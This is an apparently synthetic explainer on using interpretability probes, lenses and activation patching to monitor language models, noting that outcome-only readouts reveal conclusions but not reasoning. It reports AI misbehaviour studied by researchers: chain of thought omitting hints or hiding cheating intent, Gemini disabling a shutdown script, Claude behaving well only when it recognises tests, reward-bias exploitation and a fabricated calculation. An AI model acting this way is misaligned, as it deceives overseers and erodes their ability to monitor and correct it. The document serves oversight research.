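# Monitoring systems that reveal a model's conclusion but not how it got there

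## Reading a conclusion from inside a model

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers can record those numbers while the model runs, and the record often shows what the model is about to write. Small classifiers trained on such records can predict whether a model will refuse a request or make something up. They can also predict the final answer of a long stretch of reasoning well before it appears in the text. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) collects results of this kind.

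A monitor, which is a program that watches a model at work and raises an alarm, could use such predictions to respond before the model acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already counts probing a model's internal numbers among the techniques developers use, along with watching its actions and reading its written reasoning. But a prediction usually gives only the model's answer, refusal or upcoming action, not the steps that led to it.

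### From text to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

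A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that in "The Colosseum is in" the vector at "in" can take in something from "Colosseum" two words earlier, though never from a word that comes later. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was there, so that, with normalisation left out, the vector h after layer ℓ is

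h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and the methods below take activations as input.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. The program uses these to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again to produce the next.

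A model can handle an intermediate result in two ways. It can compute the result inside a single run, where it exists only as a pattern in the activations, or it can write the result down and read it back on later runs. It does the second in a chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13, and that the sides add up to 30. A reader can check the 13 because the model wrote it down. If the model had replied "30" straight away, the 13 would have existed only in the activations, or not at all if the model had memorised the answer.

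### Why the written reasoning is not enough

Reading the chain of thought takes little effort, needs no special tools, and catches some misbehaviour. Researchers from several laboratories recommended more investment in it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), though they acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour. The text can also omit what led to the answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60"), but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

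The size of the gap depends on where one looks. A keyword count in *Lie to Me* (2026) found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text. Zaman and Srivastava caution that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. Still, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) documents cases with no planted hint in which the reasoning omits important parts of a decision.

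Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

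OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists four things a monitor might receive: the model's actions, its outputs, its chain of thought and its activations. Only the activations come from inside the computation. They exist whether or not the model writes anything about its reasons, but people may not be able to interpret them.

### Training a probe

The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen label from an activation. Suppose an overseer wants to know, before a model starts its reply, whether it is going to refuse. The overseer runs the model on a large set of prompts and saves the activation h at one layer on the last token of each prompt. Then the model finishes its replies, and the overseer labels each prompt 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. The probe has the form

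p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a vector of the same length as h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability of refusal. A total of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to the labels. The overseer then checks the probe on prompts not used in training.

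The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction to measure how cleanly two kinds of activation separate.

When there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes a total for each answer and normalises the totals into probabilities. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used this kind of probe to predict upcoming tokens. The researchers sampled 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, let a model continue each one, and stored its activations. For each layer and each distance k, they trained a probe to predict the token that the model generated k positions later. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only how common each token was, because a probe that just guesses frequent tokens would otherwise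 look better than it is.

The labels for those passages came from the model's own later output, as they usually do for probes of this sort, so nobody had to annotate them by hand. The labels also determine what the probe can report. They record how each run ended, so training favours any direction w that separates the endings, whatever in the activation makes that possible. If a model refuses one request because it mentions a weapon and another because it asks for medical advice, both get the label 1, and nothing in the fitting procedure encourages the probe to distinguish them.

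A probe like this is an outcome-only readout, which reports the model's eventual answer, action or intent but not the steps before it. A typical example is the refusal probe, which outputs only "0.88, likely to refuse".

### Three things to learn from one prompt

A capable model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. To reach that answer by reasoning, it has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the number of legs a spider has, and it does both without writing out any intermediate steps.

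An overseer could use a probe trained on the model's outputs to learn that the model will answer 8. A lens, which turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, could also reveal this.

An overseer might also learn that the model represented "spider" before reaching its conclusion. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues applied a lens to this prompt and found "spider" at the model's intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Their lens therefore works on this prompt as a step readout, a method that reports intermediate results the model computed on the way to its conclusion.

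Both readings could be correct even if "spider" didn't produce the 8. "Legs" and "webs" may have appeared near the number 8 so often in the training text that the model goes straight from those words to 8, and separately activates "spider" because the text is about spiders. A list of words with "spider" at the top fits that explanation as well as it fits two-step reasoning. Telling the two apart requires intervening in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside it, the answer changed to 6.

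A model's answer, an intermediate step, and the link between them are separate things to discover, and each is harder to discover than the one before. Finding the answer requires only labels that the model itself provides. To find the step, researchers need either a guess at what to look for or a tool that can surface it without one. To test whether the step led to the answer, they need to experiment on the running model.

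### What a reader can find and what the model uses

Researchers call information decodable if it can be recovered from the activations, and causally used if altering it changes the model's output.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish, and their lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever task followed. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. "Spanish" was decodable in both tasks, but the model used that particular representation only to name the language.

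A probe's accuracy is not enough to determine which of these situations holds. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A second difficulty, described in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is that many different directions w can reach the same accuracy on the same data, so a successful probe does not identify the direction the model relies on, if it relies on any of them.

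In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could often recover a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both measures, so the gap varies from model to model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into smaller components and deleted some of them. Deleting components that the model shared with a probe flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe. Many of the components with weight in the probe seem to have been useful for little besides the probe's own predictions.

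The standard test of whether a model uses a piece of information is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", that doesn't show that the model ignores the information, which may sit at another layer or position. Models also often hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy may have no visible effect.

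Steering is a blunter method that pushes behaviour one way by adding a chosen direction to the activations. It replaces h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by taking the average activation on prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts with which it complies. Adding this direction pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model away from refusing. This is evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering. As Barez and colleagues warn in their survey, a push can produce the expected behaviour through pathways that the model does not normally use.

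### Scoring a detector

Reports on how well a monitor works often give its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For the refusal probe, an AUROC of 0.9 means that if we randomly draw one prompt the model refused and one it answered, the refused prompt gets the higher score 90% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the score at which the operator chooses to raise an alarm. If a service handles 200,000 harmless requests a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor will raise 2,000 false alarms a day, even if its AUROC is good.

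For an outcome-only readout, AUROC and the false positive rate both measure how well the detector's scores match the outcome labels. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 and a false positive rate of zero without containing any information about how the model reached its conclusion. That hardly matters to an operator who has a second to block the deletion of a database and needs to know that the deletion is coming, but perhaps little more. However, a probe that outputs "refusal", however accurate, can't help an investigator establish whether a model turned down a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Much oversight falls between these cases, where it is much less clear which decisions can be made from the conclusion alone.

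## Which oversight decisions need more than the conclusion

Overseers may use a monitor's reading to stop an output or send it for human review, work out what caused it, predict what the model will do in untested conditions, or change the model so that the problem does not return. The conclusion alone is enough for a decision if learning how the model reached it would not change what the overseer should do.

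### Stopping or escalating an output

An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may be about to delete a database without permission, either because it misread its instructions or because it is following a command that an attacker hid in a web page. The operator should block the deletion in both cases, so an accurate and timely readout of the coming action is enough. The same readout is enough to send the case to a human reviewer, though the reviewer will probably then want to know why the agent was going to delete the database.

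Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a truthful verdict could be enough even for systems whose plans people cannot follow. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted footage people would like best. The footage may look good because the actions protect the diamond, or because they swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, so in principle the system could answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the overseers can reject the plan without knowing how the trick would have worked.

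A readout of the predictor's output would not help here, because it would correctly report that the footage shows a diamond. The overseers need a verdict on what was really in front of the camera, including a little about how it came to be there. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether a person looks the same as yesterday because nothing happened or because someone swapped in a lookalike to fool the camera, but they do not ask for a description of the swap.

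A truthful verdict is hard to get. The natural method is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions, on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the labels contain no mistakes, both give the same answers on every training scene. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the people watching, which is when the overseers most need a truthful verdict. So an overseer can block plans without knowing the predictor's steps, but needs some reason to think that the reporter is a translator, and its record on easy scenes does not provide one.

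### Diagnosing a cause

For diagnosis, the conclusion shows what needs explaining and which runs to study, but it rarely provides the explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared three ways Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, arrived at numbers in arithmetic problems. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that show how internal features (patterns that often correspond to a concept) contribute to one another and to the output. Because the graphs describe a more readable replacement for the model, the researchers checked them by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as the graphs predicted.

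When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it actually computed the square root of 64 to get 0.8. The other problems needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute, at least not directly. In one run it said it was using a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8.

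The model wrote 0.8 once because it took a square root and once because it worked backwards from the user's answer. A probe that correctly predicted "0.8" would have given the same reading both times. Changing the user's suggestion distinguished the two cases, because the reasoning about the cosine always ended at whatever answer the user proposed, while the model still computed the root of 64 as 8.

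This kind of diagnosis is hard to produce on demand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in the arithmetic case they already had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's hint.

### The same-conclusion argument

The two 0.8s illustrate a general result. Let R be the model's route, C its conclusion and M the monitor's output, and suppose that M depends only on C, perhaps with some random noise. Write I(R;M) for the mutual information between R and M, which is the average number of bits by which seeing M reduces uncertainty about R. Then

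I(R;M) ≤ I(R;C).

To see why, note that the information C and M jointly carry about R splits in two ways:

I(R;C) + I(R;M|C) = I(R;M) + I(R;C|M).

The vertical bar means "given". Because M depends only on C, it adds no information about R once C is known, so I(R;M|C) = 0. The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality.

If both routes always lead to 0.8, the conclusion carries no information about the route, so the monitor's output carries none either. A larger probe or more training data can't change that. If made-up answers tend to differ from computed ones, for example by being wrong more often, the conclusion does carry some information about the route, and the monitor's output can carry at most that much.

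The argument is weaker for real probes because they read the whole activation, h. The same proof then gives only I(R;M) ≤ I(R;h), which may hardly restrict I(R;M) at all. Two runs that both end in 0.8 could produce probe scores of 0.97 and 0.81, and the gap could reflect the route. But the probe's developers trained it on labels that record answers and tested it against answers too. If its scores also carry information about the route, nobody has checked what that information is or whether it would still be there on new inputs.

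Activations do contain information about how a model reached its answer in at least one setting. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. They called an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it chose that option both with and without the hint. The model gives the hinted answer in both cases, and the researchers kept only runs whose chain of thought did not appear to mention the hint.

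Their probes could still partly separate the groups. Probes that read the activation at the end of the chain of thought did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text, though only modestly so on Llama. A stronger reader might have narrowed the gap. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes predicted which runs would turn out motivated with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but not good enough to settle an individual case.

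Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each question with and without hints to get labels for how the model reached its answer, then trained these probes on those labels. Their result shows that a probe can learn something about how the model reached its answer from activations. It is not evidence that an ordinary answer probe has done so, because that probe is trained only on answers.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

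The route matters for prediction when a change in conditions affects one route more than another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a hint from the user, and every hint is right. The model computes 900 of the answers for itself and copies the other 100 from the hints, so all 1,000 are correct. For an overseer who somehow knew about this split, the uncertainty about the route behind a randomly chosen answer would be

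−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Learning that the answer is correct leaves the uncertainty at 0.47 bits, because the answer would have been correct by either route.

Now suppose the hints become wrong. The model still computes 900 answers correctly, but it copies 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 90%. No readout of the original answers, however early or accurate, would have predicted this. Those 1,000 answers would have looked the same whether the model had copied none of them or all of them, but its accuracy after the change would have been 100% in the first case and zero in the second. A good answer probe may even continue to predict every answer before the model writes it, including the wrong ones.

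The overseer could have discovered the copying by removing the hints. If the model then guessed among four options on the 100 questions whose answers it had copied, it would get about 75 wrong. This test doesn't require access to activations, but somebody has to suspect the hints. A model may rely on something that nobody thought to remove, such as a familiar pairing of words that lets it answer a multi-step question without working through the steps.

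Training on results has a similar problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training condition. Feedback on behaviour can't distinguish such goals. If nothing else in the training method favours one capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. In one of their examples, a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. If every training label is correct, the two predictions agree until the model meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

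Friedl and colleagues apply this to the problem of the truthful reporter. The method may produce a simulator of the evaluator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions is a simulator. With perfect feedback, the theorem shows only that the failure can happen, not how often. It also doesn't rule out training that uses something besides behaviour, such as feedback from interpretability methods, which Friedl and colleagues suggest.

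Researchers have debated whether to supervise a model's results or its reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising process, which means breaking a task into steps that people understand and giving feedback on each one. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. For a forecast decades ahead there may be no result to train on, and where a result exists, a capable system may learn to game the way people measure it. A reader of Ought's post replied that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that in vision and language, systems trained end to end on results had beaten more structured ones.

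Experiments in mathematics gave some support to each side. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, with less labelling. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%, but only with feedback on steps or a learned imitation of it. A grader who checked only answers would have missed this improvement. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and found that supervising steps led to more correct answers too. Its best system solved 78% of a representative sample.

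Later work complicated the case for rewarding reasoning steps. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers, and reported that reward models for individual steps brought too little benefit to justify the extra computation. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and still cheated at a significant rate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recommends against treating a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without additional verification. Rewarding good written steps may well improve them, but a developer who wants to predict behaviour in new conditions still has to find out whether those steps produce the answer.

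### Repairing the model

When an overseer is repairing a model, the conclusion shows what to fix, and the overseer can test the repair by checking whether the unwanted output goes away. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued that useful work often needs only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and now recommends choosing a practical task, trying the simplest methods first and judging them by results. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

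*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal and was warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This action is consistent with a model trying to preserve itself, but also with a model given two instructions it can't both follow. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the instructions conflicted, so they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then always complied. The researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals to choose this fix, but they did need more information than the action itself provided.

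Google DeepMind's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. As Google DeepMind points out, the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. But they had the right idea about the cause, which they could not have learned from the 0% score. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that it is hard to verify that an intervention like this has removed the effect of recognising a test and has not just had side effects.

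A clue about the cause of a fault can also lead to a repair outside the model, such as correcting its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers investigated early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in the wrong language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Without that clue, a monitor could still have caught each reply in the wrong language and requested another.

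Knowing the cause can also show that seemingly unrelated faults are connected. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model followed a poem with an extra rhyme about writing the poem, advised someone who asked about law schools to call the emergency services, and recommended adding chocolate to soup. Features representing the reward models' biases contributed to all three faults, which an overseer who saw only the outputs might have reported as separate bugs. Suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%, and mentions of the emergency number from 42% to 6%.

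In the soup answer, most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features, apparently because training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A developer who checked only that answer would have approved the repair, even though the stronger influence towards chocolate was still in the model.

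## Reading a planned word or action before it is written

A monitor can stop an action only if its reading arrives before the action. An operator who wants to block a deletion would ideally know about it by the end of the user's request, or at least before the model writes the first token of the command. Researchers have tested such early readings on rhymes, story characters and calls to software tools. Their probes often predict the output well, but it is much less clear how often the model relies on the information the probes detect.

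### How to probe for a planned output

Suppose a model has to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and a researcher wants to know whether it has settled on the rhyming word by the time the first line ends. The researcher would:

1. Choose a position before the output, here the line break after the first line, and save the activations there.
2. Let the model write its line, and use the word at the end of it as the label. An answer key won't do, because the model may write something else.
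3. Fit a separate probe for each layer, since the word may be decodable at only some of them.
4. Test the probes on couplets left out of training.
5. Compare them with a predictor that never sees the activations, such as one that guesses common words or one that reads only the text of the prompt.
6. Intervene: replace or shift the activation at the line break, let the model write the line again, and check whether the rhyme changes to match.

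Good results in the first five steps show that the word can be decoded at the line break. The intervention tests whether the model uses the information at that position.

In many of the studies below, the model always writes its most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one outcome to use as a label. If a deployed system picks tokens partly at random, the same activation can lead to different outputs, and even a perfect probe could only give the probability of each.

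### From the next few tokens to the whole response

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single activation reveals about tokens beyond the next one. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The model uses the activation at "in" to predict "New", but that activation might already contain information about "York".

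In the method that worked best, the researchers moved the activation into a second run of the model, on a short prompt optimised for the purpose, and checked whether that run produced the later token. It did so more than 48% of the time at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where that confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

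These figures probably make the activation look more informative than it is. The researchers kept only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it was given "New" and only had to predict "York", which a language model can often do without the activation. The baseline corrects for some of this, but GPT-J is far better at predicting what follows "New" than a table of token pairs is.

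Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a whole response from the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones. They predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. Two more probes predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly. The probes that chose between categories all beat random guessing, and the predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones. Performance fell on new datasets but stayed above chance. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probe.

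Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a prompt's wording can already be used to predict a lot about the response. Hard maths problems need more steps than easy ones, so a probe could predict the number of steps by recognising hard problems, without finding anything like a plan. Dong and colleagues left open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes did about as well as before, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the last token's activations at every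 layer, and so everything the probe could have read, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

So the models mostly did not take the animal from the place where the probe found it. They may have chosen it later, using the same clues in the opening sentence that the probe used, or they may have also stored the choice at other positions. The sentences show little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

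Hanna and Ameisen also point out that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would be easy to predict many tokens ahead, even though it needs no plan. A prediction can still be useful to an operator who wants a warning, whether or not it comes from a plan, as long as the pattern behind it continues to hold.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models write long lists of guesses at people's heights, and used the activations to predict later numbers in the list. The predictions were much weaker for numbers further ahead. But predictions made eight tokens ahead improved as the list got longer, until the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. The researchers think a prompt written by a person leaves the model unsure how to continue, so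 it revises its early plans as its own text accumulates. Another possible explanation is that the lists settled into a pattern. In either case, a probe that works well late in a response may be much less reliable at the start, when a warning would be most useful.

### The planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that a model can use a plan. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half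 of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan.

The suppression changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, because "Like a starving" makes sense before "rabbit" but not before "habit". Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it has both effects. In forward planning, an earlier representation causes the model to produce a particular later word, and in backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

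*Where's the Plan?* tested the line break in three families of open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model then wrote its own second line for each one. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from activations at the last word of the first line, at the line break, or at one of the tokens that followed. They tested the probes on the other 200 couplets.

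The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. At that distance in ordinary passages from The Pile, the researchers' probes did no better than the token-frequency baseline. In couplets, a probe at the line break did far better. It also beat probes at the first few tokens of the new line, even though those were closer to the rhyme, so something about the line break itself seemed to matter. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's advantage over the probe at the first new token grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage.

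With only these results, an overseer would conclude that the largest model in each of the three families already encodes the rhyme at the line break. The researchers then patched activations using five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model continued the "fright" line, they replaced one activation with its counterpart from the "fear" run. They counted the patch as successful if the model ended its line with a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear". They collected 20 continuations per pair at each layer.

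| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The table shows how often the rhyme changed when the researchers patched all layers of a position at once. When they patched one layer at a time, patching the line break in Gemma-3-27B had its largest effect at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the rhymes. Patching the line break in the other two models had almost no effect at any layer. In Gemma, patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break started to work. The model seems to move the rhyme from one position to the other at that depth.

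The researchers traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. Patching only what those five heads carried from the last word to the line break changed 57% of the rhymes, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Steering showed the same pattern in all three models. The exact percentages are less certain because there were five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around Gemma's 63% is 48% to 78%.

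In Qwen and Llama, the line break may collect the sound of the word before it without any later position reading it from there. Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism consistent with this in smaller Qwen-3 models. The model starts its second line with little planning. Later, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match. A probe at the line break can predict the rhyme in such a model because the probe and the model both depend on the last word of the first line.

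Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models of 1B to 32B parameters towards a new rhyme by changing a single activation near the end of the first line. In most of the models, this worked about as often as they rhymed normally, and the researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal from 1B upwards. But they edited each model where steering had the most effect, which according to *Where's the Plan?* was usually the last word of the line. If an edit there makes "wing" look like a word that ends in "-ight", even a model that has no plan and looks back only when it needs a rhyme will end the next line on "-ight".

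Maar and colleagues have better evidence in the words before the rhyme. Gemma2 9B continued a line that ended in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the first version well before the last word. The researchers also removed the last word from second lines that the models had written normally, then asked the model to complete them without the first line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words did lead towards the rhyme to some degree.

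Hanna and Ameisen ran a harder test on Qwen-3 models of up to 14B parameters. They steered a model towards a new rhyme and checked whether the line it then wrote made that rhyme easier to reach than the original line did. The 14B model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhyming without steering, so there was forward planning. However, there was no strong sign of backward planning, because the new line did not make the rhyme easier to reach.

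The same models did plan backwards over a single word. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", and a model can only choose "an" over "a" reliably if it already represents something about the noun to come. The 14B model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had chosen the wrong article made "an" more likely. But a plan that covers one word gives a monitor hardly any warning. Hanna and Ameisen expect planning to become more reliable at larger scales, and the largest model in their circuit study was 14B, so the results are weak evidence of how far ahead today's strongest models plan.

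A probe on Qwen3-32B could be as useful as one on Gemma-3-27B for warning of a planned rhyme. If an overseer tried to prevent the rhyme by editing the activation that the probe reads, this would often work in Gemma, but Qwen would still write the same rhyme.

### Which tool the model will call

To call a tool, an agent writes the name of a function, such as one that sends an email, and a program runs it. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the choice of tool at the last token of the prompt. They made a "tool vector" for each tool by averaging the activations from two or three requests that call for it. They then matched a new request to the tool with the closest vector.

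To switch a model's choice of tool, researchers steered it along the difference between two tools' vectors. The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs, each with a starting tool and a target tool. Across eight models with 4B to 27B parameters, the steered model wrote the target tool's full name for 56–78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

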